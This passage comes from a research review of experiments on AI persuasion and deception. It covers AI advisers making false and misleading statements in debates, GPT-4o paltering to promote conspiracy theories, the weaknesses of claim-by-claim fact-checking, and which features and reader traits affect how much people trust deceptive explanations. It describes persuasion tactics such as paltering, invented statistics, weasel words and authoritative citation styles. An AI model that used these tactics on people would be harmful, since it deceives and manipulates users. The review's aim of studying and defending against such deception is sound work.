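An invented statistic can influence even readers who doubt it. Yeo and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud while they read arguments that used the two most successful strategies. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but said the situation seemed possible without the numbers. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, read that switching to electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by over 90%. This reader doubted the figure but said, "I guess it could be like that", and became neutral on the ban.

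These readers seem to have judged the statistic separately from the causal argument, which was that electric cars produce less pollution, so replacing petrol cars would make the air cleaner. That argument is plausible without the 90% figure, so readers who rejected the figure could still accept the argument. But whether a ban is worth its drawbacks depends on how much cleaner the air would be. A reader who mentally changes "90%" to "quite a lot" has rejected the false figure but still accepted, without evidence, that the benefit is large.

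Arguments that exploited uncertainty changed the question readers were trying to answer. One participant had associated drones mainly with hidden cameras and privacy, and became more favourable to regulation after reading an argument about collisions with aircraft. Another said that arguments about future consequences seem stronger "because no one knows the future". Readers can't rule out a claim that waiting could be disastrous, so they may choose the side that seems safer. This isn't always a mistake. Drones can collide with aircraft, so the first participant may have changed their mind for a good reason.

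The strategies did not work on everyone. One participant noticed that an argument was one-sided, began thinking of counterarguments and moved slightly against it. Interviews with ten people can suggest how persuasion happens, but not how often each reaction occurs. In the main experiment, the most common reasons people gave for changing their opinion were that the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning (52.8%) and that it offered a new perspective (49.1%). Only 34.4% said it felt authoritative.

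### False and misleading statements in live conversations

Claude wrote each argument in that experiment using one assigned strategy. Jones and colleagues examined what models do when they can choose their own methods. They had GPT-5.5 label the tactics in 3,563 conversations about their puzzles. The adviser was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in most of these conversations and a human in the rest.

When the AI advisers had to defend a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. When they defended a right answer, the figures were 7% and 5%. Some of the false statements made for right answers were plain errors. For example, when the model argued for the right answer on whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball, it repeatedly overstated how high Mount Everest would be on an Earth shrunk to the size of the ball.

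Advisers made misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4%). Part of the reason is that the prompt explicitly allowed false information, and it is hard to defend a wrong answer to a logic puzzle without saying something false. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. It half fills the jar on day 9, but some advisers had to argue for day 5. The AI advisers among them conceded 54% of the time.

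Misleading statements predicted success better than false ones. The odds that an AI adviser succeeded were about 1.5 times as high when it had made misleading statements, after adjusting for factors such as the participant's initial confidence and whether the answer was right. False statements did not predict success, but nearly every argument for a wrong answer contained them, which left few conversations without them for comparison. Appeals to authority predicted failure, but this association disappeared when Jones and colleagues accounted for the other tactics. The initial association fits the weak results for authority misuse in the experiment by Yeo and colleagues.

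None of this establishes that misleading statements caused the success. A model may change tactics once a participant starts to agree with it, and when the researchers looked only at the adviser's first message, misleading statements no longer predicted success. The two human raters also often disagreed about which statements were misleading, even though they were trained and had a written definition. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 for false statements but only 0.36 for misleading ones.

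### Persuading people with accurate claims only

Misleading someone with statements that are each true is called paltering. The vaccine argument from the first section could be rewritten with three true statements: vaccine makers freeze-dry some of their products, freeze-drying uses a lot of energy, and energy production is the largest source of greenhouse gases. Together they suggest that vaccines are an important cause of climate change, but the argument leaves out that the vaccine industry uses only a small share of the world's energy.

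Costello and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories under a similar restriction. In their second experiment, the prompt allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence. In the third, they removed that permission and told the model to always use "accurate and truthful arguments". Promotion then raised belief by about 5 points instead of about 12, while debunking lowered belief about as much as before.

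The fact-check suggests that the model largely followed the instruction. Perplexity's Sonar, an AI model that can search the web, scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers averaged the scores.

| Model and instruction | Accuracy when promoting | Accuracy when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent evidence | 70 | 79 |
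| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 90 | 91 |

The rise from 77 to 90 implies that GPT-4o could recognise many of the false claims it would otherwise have made. But the averages only roughly measure how honest the evidence was, because they include background facts that do little to support either side. In the later version of the study, Costello and colleagues counted only checkable claims that argued for the assigned side, usually 10 to 20 per conversation.

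In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory accurately, it did not really argue for the theory. It often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it introduced accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, which lowered the overall result.

In the conversations where the model complied, the average increase works out at about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect when the model could invent evidence. The paper describes 67% as the reduction in these conversations, but its averages are consistent only if 67% is the share of the effect that remained. On these figures, a little over half of the overall fall came from weaker arguments for the theories, and the rest came from the model arguing against them.

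The eight-point figure may overstate how much paltering can help a typical conspiracy theory. The model probably kept promoting the theories best supported by accurate evidence, and such evidence is easier to find for a laboratory origin of COVID-19 than for a faked Moon landing. Costello and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing theories the model was willing to promote with similar ones in the debunking group, and debunking still had a 3.2-point advantage.

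The comparison between prompts has weaknesses too. The researchers ran the experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to one prompt or the other, and participants in the third experiment averaged about 48 years old, compared with 59 in the second. But if the difference between the groups had caused the fall, debunking would probably have changed as well. The new prompt also did two things at once, so the experiment can't show whether no longer inviting the model to invent evidence would have been enough on its own.

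Even when the model was free to lie, it could raise belief substantially without relying on many false claims. In each experiment, Costello and colleagues picked out the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief in these rose by 13.4 points for the model without safeguards, 9.7 for standard GPT-4o and 8.2 under the accuracy instruction. However, the theories with the best real evidence may again be overrepresented in this subset.

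### What claim-by-claim checking misses

Automated fact-checkers often split a text into separate claims and check each one against a source. This works when the deception is in a particular claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

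The same method would pass every sentence of the rewritten vaccine argument. The argument falsely implies that vaccines matter to the climate, but no sentence states this. Readers infer it because they assume that someone who mentions the energy used in freeze-drying thinks the amount is large enough to matter. *SoK* points out that splitting a text into claims can preserve the truth of each claim but lose what the whole text implies.

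*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test for this problem called MontageLie. GPT-4o-mini rewrote summaries of books and television episodes so that the individual claims remained correct but the overall story was false. Checking each claim separately should therefore reveal no errors.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, distinguishes paltering from "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. For example, "Some experts have raised concerns about vaccine production" is almost impossible to refute because it doesn't specify which experts, what concerns or how serious they are.

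One response is to give fact-checkers more verdicts than true and false. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives AI judges a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give. The paper reports that AI judges use such verdicts less than they should.

Looking for missing context is harder than looking for false claims, because every explanation leaves something out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight kinds of omission in news stories, including missing background and missing comparisons. One kind, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news. An omission is deceptive only if the missing fact would change what the reader concludes, so a checker has to work out the conclusion first. For the vaccine argument, it would need to check what share of the world's emissions comes from making vaccines,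 which isn't mentioned in any of the three sentences.

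## Logical structure, confident wording and presentation

The three true statements about freeze-drying don't prove anything about the climate. All three would still be true if vaccine makers used a millionth of the world's energy. A reader who noticed this could reject the argument without looking anything up. It therefore matters whether readers check that an explanation's reasons support its conclusion, or whether they mostly respond to features such as confident wording and citations.

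### Valid and invalid arguments

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. Here are two arguments for the vaccine headline:

- Valid, with a false premise: Whatever emits the most greenhouse gas is the leading cause of the climate crisis. Vaccine production emits the most greenhouse gas. Therefore, vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis.
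- Invalid, with a true premise: Vaccine makers use freeze-drying, which takes a lot of energy. Therefore, vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis.

A reader needs to know something about emissions to reject the first argument, but can reject the second just by asking whether the conclusion follows. Invalid deceptive explanations should therefore be easier to resist, but only if people check the reasoning, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one.

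### How much invalid reasoning weakens deception

Danry and colleagues broke each of their GPT-3 explanations into premises, inferences and a conclusion, and each researcher judged separately whether the conclusion followed. They then dropped explanations at random until they had roughly equal numbers of valid and invalid ones. They report that people believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (coefficient −0.35, p = .02). For true headlines, they report no significant difference (−0.31, p = .13). They conclude that a deceptive explanation must be logical to promote a false headline, but can discredit a true one either way.

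A significant result for false headlines and a non-significant one for true headlines don't establish that the two differ, and −0.35 and −0.31 are almost the same number. However, the second figure seems to be a reporting error. In the paper's regression table it is +0.31, and it isn't the effect on true headlines. It is the amount to add to −0.35 to get that effect, which comes to −0.04. The same regression gives these differences between the average rating after deceptive feedback and the average rating after honest feedback:

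| | Valid explanations | Invalid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.92 | +0.57 |
| True headlines | −1.22 | −1.26 |

On these figures, invalid reasoning reduced the effect of deception by more than a third on false headlines and did not reduce it on true ones. Danry and colleagues describe this pattern, but the evidence for it is borderline. The reduction was 0.39 points larger for false headlines than for true ones, with a standard error of about 0.20 if the two estimates are independent. (The published p-value of .13 comes from a slightly different test, of whether invalid reasoning moved ratings by the same amount in the same direction on both kinds of headline.) Danry and colleagues also overstate this result when they write in their discussion that invalid explanations for false headlines had no effect, since ratings were still 0.57 points higher after deceptive feedback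 than after honest feedback.

A bigger problem is that each headline had only one deceptive explanation, either valid or invalid, so the researchers could only compare valid and invalid explanations across different headlines. The 28 headlines were divided among four combinations of true or false headline and valid or invalid explanation, an average of only seven per combination. If the false headlines with invalid explanations happened to be harder to believe, their explanations would look weaker than they were.

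It is also unclear whose ratings the regression includes. Danry and colleagues write that they used only ratings from people who saw explanations, but the table lists 11,780 ratings, the total including people who saw only a verdict. The averages also suggest that the regression includes the verdict-only group. It gives false headlines an average rating of 2.58 after valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 after invalid ones, but the average among people who read deceptive explanations was 2.64, higher than both. The true effect of validity could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.35.

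For trivia statements, invalid reasoning made no clear difference (−0.13, standard error 0.19). The researchers also tested several other features of the explanations and several personal traits, and each added comparison makes it more likely that one will reach p = .02 by chance. So there is only weak evidence that people notice bad logic in arguments for false headlines.

### Long messages and words of extreme certainty

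The honest and deceptive GPT-3 texts were alike in length, tone, reading level and subjectivity, so these features are unlikely to explain why the deceptive texts moved beliefs further. They could still matter where texts differ in them. In the quiz chats that Liu and colleagues analysed, for example, Claude wrote about five times as many words per question as the paid human persuaders, in about the same number of messages.

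| Average per question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 70 | 51 | 14 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Difficult words | 17.6 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| School grade needed to read the text | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that longer and more sophisticated messages may signal expertise. They also counted hedges such as "maybe" and "probably", boosters such as "very" and "strongly", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". The human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than the models did, while the models used more maximizers.

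To estimate whether such features account for Claude's lead over the human persuaders, the researchers used mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers. The first is how much more of the feature Claude's messages contained. The second is how much compliance rose with the feature among quiz takers who had the same kind of persuader. Claude's messages contained 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words, and compliance rose 10.4 percentage points for each additional maximizer per 100 words. The product, called the indirect effect, is about 1.5 points. This is the estimated part of Claude's overall 7.6-point lead that came through maximizers.

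Liu and colleagues then put five features into one model: maximizers, boosters, hedges, total words and emotional tone. Only maximizers had a significant indirect effect, of 1.4 points. The estimate for total words was larger, at 4.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9, so length could matter more than maximizers or not at all. Claude's messages were so much longer than people's that it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of Claude's other differences.

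A mediation analysis can look more causal than it is. The researchers randomized who chatted with Claude, but not how often Claude used maximizers such as "completely". The listener's agreement may have come before the maximizers, as it may have with the tactics in Jones and colleagues' conversations. Maximizers may also appear alongside something else that persuades, such as a vivid detail. Claude wrote only about 700 words over a ten-question quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words amounts to about one extra maximizer per quiz. That one word probably made little difference, though it could be a sign of a generally more confident style.

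The word list is also a rough measure of confidence. It has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Liu and colleagues give as an example of a maximizer. A sample chat about New Zealand's location therefore counts as having no maximizers, although Claude used "definitely" three times in it. Hedging, a more obvious sign of low confidence, didn't predict compliance.

The DeepSeek v3 results are another reason for doubt. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, with 62.6% compliance on the question types shared by both experiments, compared with Claude's 67.2%. If maximizers caused compliance and the models were otherwise alike, DeepSeek should have been more persuasive. Its maximizers again had a positive indirect effect, of 1.6 points, and Liu and colleagues suggest that other features of its messages cancelled this out. That's possible, but if unmeasured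 features were strong enough to cancel the effect for DeepSeek, they could also have produced the apparent effect for Claude. The DeepSeek analysis is also inconsistent, for reasons that aren't explained. DeepSeek is 0.75 points behind the human persuaders in the mediation model but 3.2 points ahead in the simple averages.

All these estimates combine truthful and deceptive persuasion, but confidence may work differently when the speaker is wrong. When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but there was no clear fall when it argued for right answers. Liu and colleagues also found that after quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The researchers connect this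 to earlier findings that confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. The models also repeated their rhetorical habits more than people did, and quiz takers may have grown tired of them, but that alone wouldn't explain why truthful persuasion remained effective.

### Framing a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues measured features that the persuaders happened to use, but in *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) assigned the features in advance. They had Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, explain answers to exam questions from MMLU, a standard language-model benchmark, and varied four aspects of the explanation.

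| Aspect | Options | Example, for a question about choosing an investment |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Plain statement, step by step, what-if, key factors, analogy, stated uncertainty, reframing | This investment is like a basket that spreads the risk |
| Evidence | Patterns the model has learned, citations and statistics, equations and proofs | A finance journal reports better returns for such portfolios |
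| Tone | Neutral, flattering, empathetic | Investment decisions can feel overwhelming |
| Format | Plain prose, visual emphasis | Bullet points, bold type or emoji |

These options make 126 combinations. Each of the 205 participants, recruited from a US university and an online platform, saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was correct for 10 questions (the benign condition) and wrong for the other 30 (the adversarial condition). Participants rated how much they trusted each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. The researchers had already removed the least convincing explanations, so participants saw selected texts, as in the GPT-3 experiments.

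In one sample task, the AI answers that upward movement of the epiglottis keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. In its explanation, it compares the epiglottis to a lid that covers the airway and cites a physiology textbook. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against the AI's answer because the epiglottis covers the airway by folding down.

| Main reason for the rating | Average trust, correct answers | Average trust, wrong answers |
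|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Attitude to AI | 3.98 | 4.03 |
| All ratings | 4.75 | 4.38 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, which contains about 65% of ratings and where people trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. But participants gave their reason after seeing the answer, and someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to credit their own knowledge, which puts the rating in the second row. The first row may therefore contain mostly ratings from people who could not have spotted the error. Across all ratings, people trusted wrong answers 0.37 points less than correct ones, a small but real difference on a seven-point scale.

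The difference also depended heavily on the question. On easy questions, trust averaged about 3.7 for wrong answers and 5.0 for correct ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, at 4.7 compared with 4.5. They trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business too, but much less in politics and history. This fits the idea that the truth has an advantage mainly when people can check the explanation against something they know.

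The study doesn't show how much of the trust came from the explanations, because no group saw the same answers without them. Participants also never gave answers of their own, so the study measured trust but not belief.

Fan and colleagues conclude that wrong answers gain the most trust when the explanation resembles expert communication, with citations and a neutral tone. They ranked combinations of such features by the difference in trust between wrong and correct answers framed the same way. The evidence for citations is reasonably good, because four of the top ten combinations used citations and statistics and none of the bottom ten did. The ranking gives less support for a neutral tone, which appears in six of the top ten and six of the bottom ten, though it did earn more trust on average in several subjects.

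Chance probably had a large influence on the ranking. There were about 5,700 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 per combination. Combinations with equations probably had fewer, because the researchers used equations only in mathematics and logic. Equations and proofs appear in five of the top ten combinations and in all of the bottom ten.

Citations had an advantage in Fan and colleagues' study, while fake endorsements were no more persuasive than factual arguments in Yeo and colleagues' experiment. These results may differ because Fan and colleagues compared citations with a vague appeal to patterns in the model's training data, whereas Yeo and colleagues' factual arguments contained real statistics. Fan and colleagues also treated citations and statistics as a single option, so the statistics may account for the trust. This would fit the success of invented statistics in Yeo and colleagues'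 experiment.

### Assigned and measured features

Researchers have assigned some of these features at random and only measured others, so the evidence for cause and effect is uneven.

| Feature | How it came to vary | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons added to a verdict | Randomly assigned | Danry and colleagues |
| Type of reasoning, evidence, tone and format | Randomly assigned | Fan and colleagues |
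| Logical validity | Judged by the researchers, and different for different headlines | Danry and colleagues |
| Length, reading level, hedges, boosters and maximizers | Counted after the chats | Liu and colleagues |

Researchers could test validity properly by writing a valid and an invalid argument for the same false headline and randomly assigning each person one of them to read. They could test maximizers by adding or removing "completely" and leaving the rest of the message alone. Even random assignment doesn't isolate a feature if the model rewrites the whole explanation to include it. When Fan and colleagues asked Llama for a citation, it also had to supply a claim for the source to support, so readers received new content as well as a more authoritative style.

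## Which people resist deceptive explanations

Individuals differed widely around the averages reported so far. In the quiz that Liu and colleagues ran, some people chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for on only 10% of questions, and others chose it every time. Luck accounts for part of this, because each person faced only about five questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. If everyone had been equally easy to mislead, compliance on those questions would have had a standard deviation of a little over 20 percentage points, but it was 32. Differences in the questions people got may explain some of the extra spread, but probably not all of it.

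Several teams have looked for traits that predict who resists. Their findings conflict on every trait that more than one of them reports.

| Trait | Danry and colleagues: GPT-3 on news headlines | Yeo and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4 on policy topics | Costello and colleagues: GPT-4o and newer models on conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | No clear effect | Less movement | Not reported |
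| Self-rated knowledge | More belief in false headlines, according to the paper | Less movement | Not reported |
| Importance of the topic to the person | Not reported | No overall effect | Not reported |
| Trust in AI | More belief in wrong verdicts | No clear effect | More movement in both directions |

### Cognitive reflection

The cognitive reflection test uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. In earlier research, people who did well on the test were also better at spotting misinformation, so they might also be better at seeing through deceptive explanations.

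Danry and colleagues found no clear sign that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were better at resisting wrong AI verdicts. They estimated how cognitive reflection changed the effect of these verdicts, with and without explanations, for true and false headlines. None of the four estimates was statistically significant. They suggest that people may have deferred to the AI instead of thinking for themselves, or that unfamiliar facts may have overwhelmed them. High scorers may also have already been judging headlines about as well as they could. The experiment didn't test these possibilities.

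It also couldn't rule out a useful amount of protection. In one estimate for false headlines, each standard deviation of cognitive reflection made deception 0.09 points less effective (p = .20). That p-value implies a 95% range from 0.23 points less effective to 0.05 points more effective. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, so a reduction of 0.23 would be about a third of the effect.

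Yeo and colleagues did find that high scorers changed their views less than low scorers when an argument opposed their initial view (coefficient −0.32, on a scale from 1 to 7). When an argument supported their view, the test score made little difference. The gap between high and low scorers was largest for topic manipulation (1.73 points) and manipulative framing (0.84 points), two of the eight deceptive strategies. Those two figures are uncertain because each strategy had only about 60 readers. The researchers split them into three groups by test score, which leaves about 20 per group if the split was even.

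Both teams used only three questions, so one lucky guess could noticeably change someone's score. A noisy test tends to hide real relationships, which might explain why Danry and colleagues found none.

The tasks also differed. Danry and colleagues presented the AI as a checker of news headlines, and a reader can't work out just by thinking carefully whether rats overran a restaurant in New York. Yeo and colleagues used policy arguments, where a careful reader can notice that an attack on the motives of establishment doctors doesn't address whether anti-ageing therapy works. This difference would explain the result for topic manipulation. But careful readers should then have had a clear advantage against logical fallacies too, and Yeo and colleagues don't report one.

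### Knowledge and involvement

Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines after deceptive explanations (coefficient 0.18, p = .02). They suggest overconfidence as a reason. However, 0.18 is an interaction term in a regression. It describes how the link between knowledge and belief changed when a deceptive explanation was present, and the link itself is the sum of several terms. Adding them up gives the difference in rating that went with one standard deviation more self-rated knowledge:

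| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | −0.11 | +0.33 |
| Wrong verdict only | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| Honest explanation | −0.18 | +0.25 |
| Deceptive explanation | −0.05 | +0.21 |

After deceptive explanations, the self-described experts believed false headlines very slightly less than other people did, but they lost most of the advantage they had on false headlines with the other kinds of feedback. That is still worrying, but it doesn't show that feeling knowledgeable made people more gullible than others.

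This reading brings the result closer to that of Yeo and colleagues, who found that people more familiar with a topic moved less when an argument opposed their view (−0.19 points per standard deviation). Familiarity made the most difference against the two most successful strategies, which were uncertainty exploitation (dwelling on risks nobody can disprove; coefficient −0.67) and information manipulation (which includes inventing statistics; −0.36). One participant, thinking aloud while reading an uncertainty exploitation argument about an unfamiliar issue, said "I feel like I can only see it in fragments" and was open to the AI's framing.

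Both teams asked people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. Yeo and colleagues asked "How familiar are you with this topic?" before people read the argument. Danry and colleagues asked how knowledgeable people were, apparently after they had seen the AI's feedback. This order could matter a lot, because someone who has just read a confident paragraph about freeze-drying may feel better informed about vaccine production. If convincing explanations raise both belief and the feeling of knowledge, the two will be correlated even when real knowledge protects people.

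Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers less on easy questions. This comes a little closer to testing the effect of knowledge, but it compares questions, so it doesn't show that people who know more are more likely to resist.

Yeo and colleagues also asked participants how important each topic was to them, which they call topic involvement. Their abstract lists low involvement among the traits that made people vulnerable, but involvement had no overall effect on persuasion (p = .58). It mattered only when the argument used manipulative framing or emotional manipulation and, again, only when it opposed the reader's view. The direction of this effect is unclear. The text describes larger shifts among people who cared less, but the published coefficients are positive (0.56 and 0.37). Since the negative coefficients for knowledge and cognitive reflection indicate resistance,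 positive ones read the same way would mean that people who cared more moved further. The text is probably right and the involvement coefficients coded the other way round, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Trust in AI and other characteristics

People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong verdicts. Explanations made those verdicts more persuasive, but Danry and colleagues conclude that trust played no role in this added effect, as the gap between more and less trusting people did not widen. By the same calculation as for knowledge, one standard deviation more trust went with ratings 0.35 points higher for false headlines after a deceptive explanation, and 0.20 points lower for true ones.

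It is unclear whether distrust helped people resist the deceptive explanations or resulted from noticing the deception, because participants answered the trust questions after the whole task. Someone who noticed that the AI was wrong about several headlines would have resisted its feedback on those headlines and then reported low trust. The ratings after honest explanations fit this second possibility fairly well. If low trust mostly reflected a general suspicion of AI, distrustful people should have ignored the honest explanations too, but the differences by trust level were small there (0.01 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones).

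Yeo and colleagues used the same six-question trust scale, covering ability, benevolence and integrity, but gave it to people before the arguments and asked about AI in general. Trust had no clear effect on how much people's views shifted (p = .11).

Costello and colleagues also measured trust beforehand, using one item about "AI technologies like ChatGPT". They pooled their four experiments and used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict a larger or smaller effect. The effect was each person's "swing", the expected movement when the model promotes a conspiracy theory plus the expected movement when it debunks one. The swing averaged 17.5 points out of 100 in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter.

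Each standard deviation of trust added a modest 5.4 points to the swing, or about 2.7 points in each direction if it divides evenly. Yeo and colleagues had far fewer participants and could have missed an effect of that size. So trust probably makes people somewhat easier to sway, though one question is a weak measure of trust.

The swing was 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in how often people used AI. Perhaps frequent users had learned what chatbots get wrong, or had already heard similar arguments from one. More educated people had a slightly smaller swing (−1.6 points, p = .04). Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with the swing.

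The theory a person chose mattered more than most personal traits. The average swing was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 points for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base. Someone who looks resistant may have chosen a theory on which few people change their minds.

### Discernment or stubbornness

A person who barely changes their mind after a deceptive argument may have spotted the deception or may just be stubborn. Checking whether they still accept honest arguments helps tell these apart.

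The swing adds movement towards the truth to movement away from it, so it can't show whether frequent AI users are good at spotting false claims about conspiracies or ignore chatbots whatever they argue. Costello and colleagues do report the two directions separately for women and men. Women moved about 4 points further than men when the model debunked a theory, with no clear difference when it promoted one. That looks more like discernment than stubbornness, although there may have been a small difference when the model promoted a theory.

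Yeo and colleagues had a control group that read arguments relying only on facts, but they don't report whether cognitive reflection or knowledge also reduced movement in that group, and their overall model pools it with the deceptive groups. The protective effect of knowledge varied by strategy, but this doesn't show that knowledgeable people were responding to the deception. The effect was largest for the strategies that moved readers most, and general stubbornness would produce the same pattern. If knowledgeable people always move a third less than others, they move 0.5 points less on an argument that moves others by 1.5, but only 0.1 less on one that moves others by 0.3.

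The experiment by Danry and colleagues allows a better check because it used headlines, which are true or false, unlike policy opinions. For each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines was 0.43 points wider after honest explanations and 0.26 points wider after deceptive ones. People who felt knowledgeable were therefore better at telling true from false in both cases, and they didn't do it by rejecting everything. Some of them may just have remembered the news. A person who recalls reading about the Chipotle rats will probably feel knowledgeable about the story and also rate it as true.

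The same calculation shows a trade-off for trust. One standard deviation less trust was associated with a gap 0.55 points wider after deceptive explanations and 0.14 points narrower after honest ones. Taken at face value, these figures imply that distrust improved people's judgement only if more than about a fifth of the explanations were deceptive. On average, a person using a chatbot that is nearly always right would do better to trust it. The figures may also overstate the benefit of distrust if some people distrusted the AI because they had caught it in a falsehood.

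### Resistance that develops during a conversation

Liu and colleagues' quiz takers seem to have become somewhat more discerning as the quiz went on. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Compliance with its right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be chance (p = .11). The pattern was nearly the same with DeepSeek v3, where compliance fell by 1.29 points per question for wrong answers and 0.43 for right ones. With human persuaders, compliance hardly changed.

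Compliance with right answers fell slightly, and by almost the same amount for both models, so the fall may be real, and some of the growing suspicion may have spread to honest arguments. But the gap between compliance with Claude's right answers and compliance with its wrong ones grew by about 10 points over the quiz. People who were just becoming more stubborn would have resisted both kinds of argument.

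Quiz takers who already know an answer can notice when the persuader argues against it. This may be why overall compliance with Claude fell by about 12 points after people resisted one of its wrong answers. Overall compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4% after people resisted one of DeepSeek's.

People who resist persuasion probably know more than average to begin with, which could make later compliance look lower even if nobody had learned anything. But the same would be true of people who resisted a human persuader, and compliance with human persuaders only fell from 60.0% to 59.1%. This selection effect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall in compliance with AI persuaders.

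This second result is limited because overall compliance combines right and wrong answers. The question-by-question trends suggest that most of the fall came from wrong answers, but Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for people who had just resisted persuasion. Some of them may have stopped listening to Claude altogether. The analyses were also exploratory, and the persuader argued for a wrong answer about half the time. An AI that misleads people once in fifty answers would give them far fewer chances to catch it.

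### Suspecting an AI author

People may also become more critical when they think an AI wrote an argument. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) recorded debates between a person and a GPT-4-era model, and between two such models. They used audio with two similar male voices so that writing style and typing speed wouldn't reveal whether a speaker was a person or a model. Three groups of listeners then reported whether each debate had changed their position.

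| What listeners knew | Share reporting a changed position |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI involvement | 62.0% |
| One or both speakers were AI, but not which | 34.1% |
| Exactly which speakers were AI | 34.9% |

The vague information had as much effect as the exact information, so suspicion alone may be enough. The informed listeners also criticised the models' arguments more, although they generally said that knowing about the AI hadn't affected their choice of winner.

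Each group had only five people, so although the percentages cover many debates, two or three unusually open-minded listeners in the first group could account for most of the difference. The debates weren't designed to be deceptive, and some were on questions without a right answer, such as whether cats are better than dogs. A changed position could also mean that the human speaker had persuaded the listener. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that suspicion makes people harder to persuade, but no evidence on whether it helps them tell honest arguments from deceptive ones.

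Other results suggest that knowing that an explanation comes from an AI makes less difference. In the small GPT-3 experiment from 2022, which did use deceptive explanations, naming an AI instead of a human fact-checker as their source had no detectable effect. Costello and colleagues did not hide from participants that they were talking to an AI, yet most of the models tested still raised belief in conspiracy theories.

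## Prompts to think critically and explanations framed as questions

Telling people that an AI wrote an argument may make them warier of it, but doesn't help them find its flaws. Researchers have tried three ways of getting people to examine an AI's answer more closely while they judge it.

The simplest prompt is an instruction such as "Check whether these reasons support the conclusion." It assumes that people can find a flaw but don't bother to look for one. A reader who does this check might notice that the freeze-drying argument omits how much greenhouse gas vaccine makers emit. But readers can ignore the instruction, and it is little use to those who don't know what to look for.

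Forced steps, which designers call cognitive forcing functions, are harder to ignore. The software might hide the AI's view until the person has given their own answer, hide it for a fixed time, or require a written response before the person can continue. Answering first gives people a view to compare with the AI's, and waiting gives them time to form one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces these steps to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

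The AI can also frame its explanation as a question. For the vaccine headline, it might ask, "If a process uses a lot of energy, does it follow that it is the leading cause of the climate crisis?" instead of explaining why the headline is false. The question points to a particular gap in the argument and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

### Reflection prompts and forced responses against a manipulative chatbot

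Few experiments have tested these methods on people whom an AI was deliberately misleading. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (December 2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, still described critical-thinking courses aimed at AI deception as something researchers could develop.

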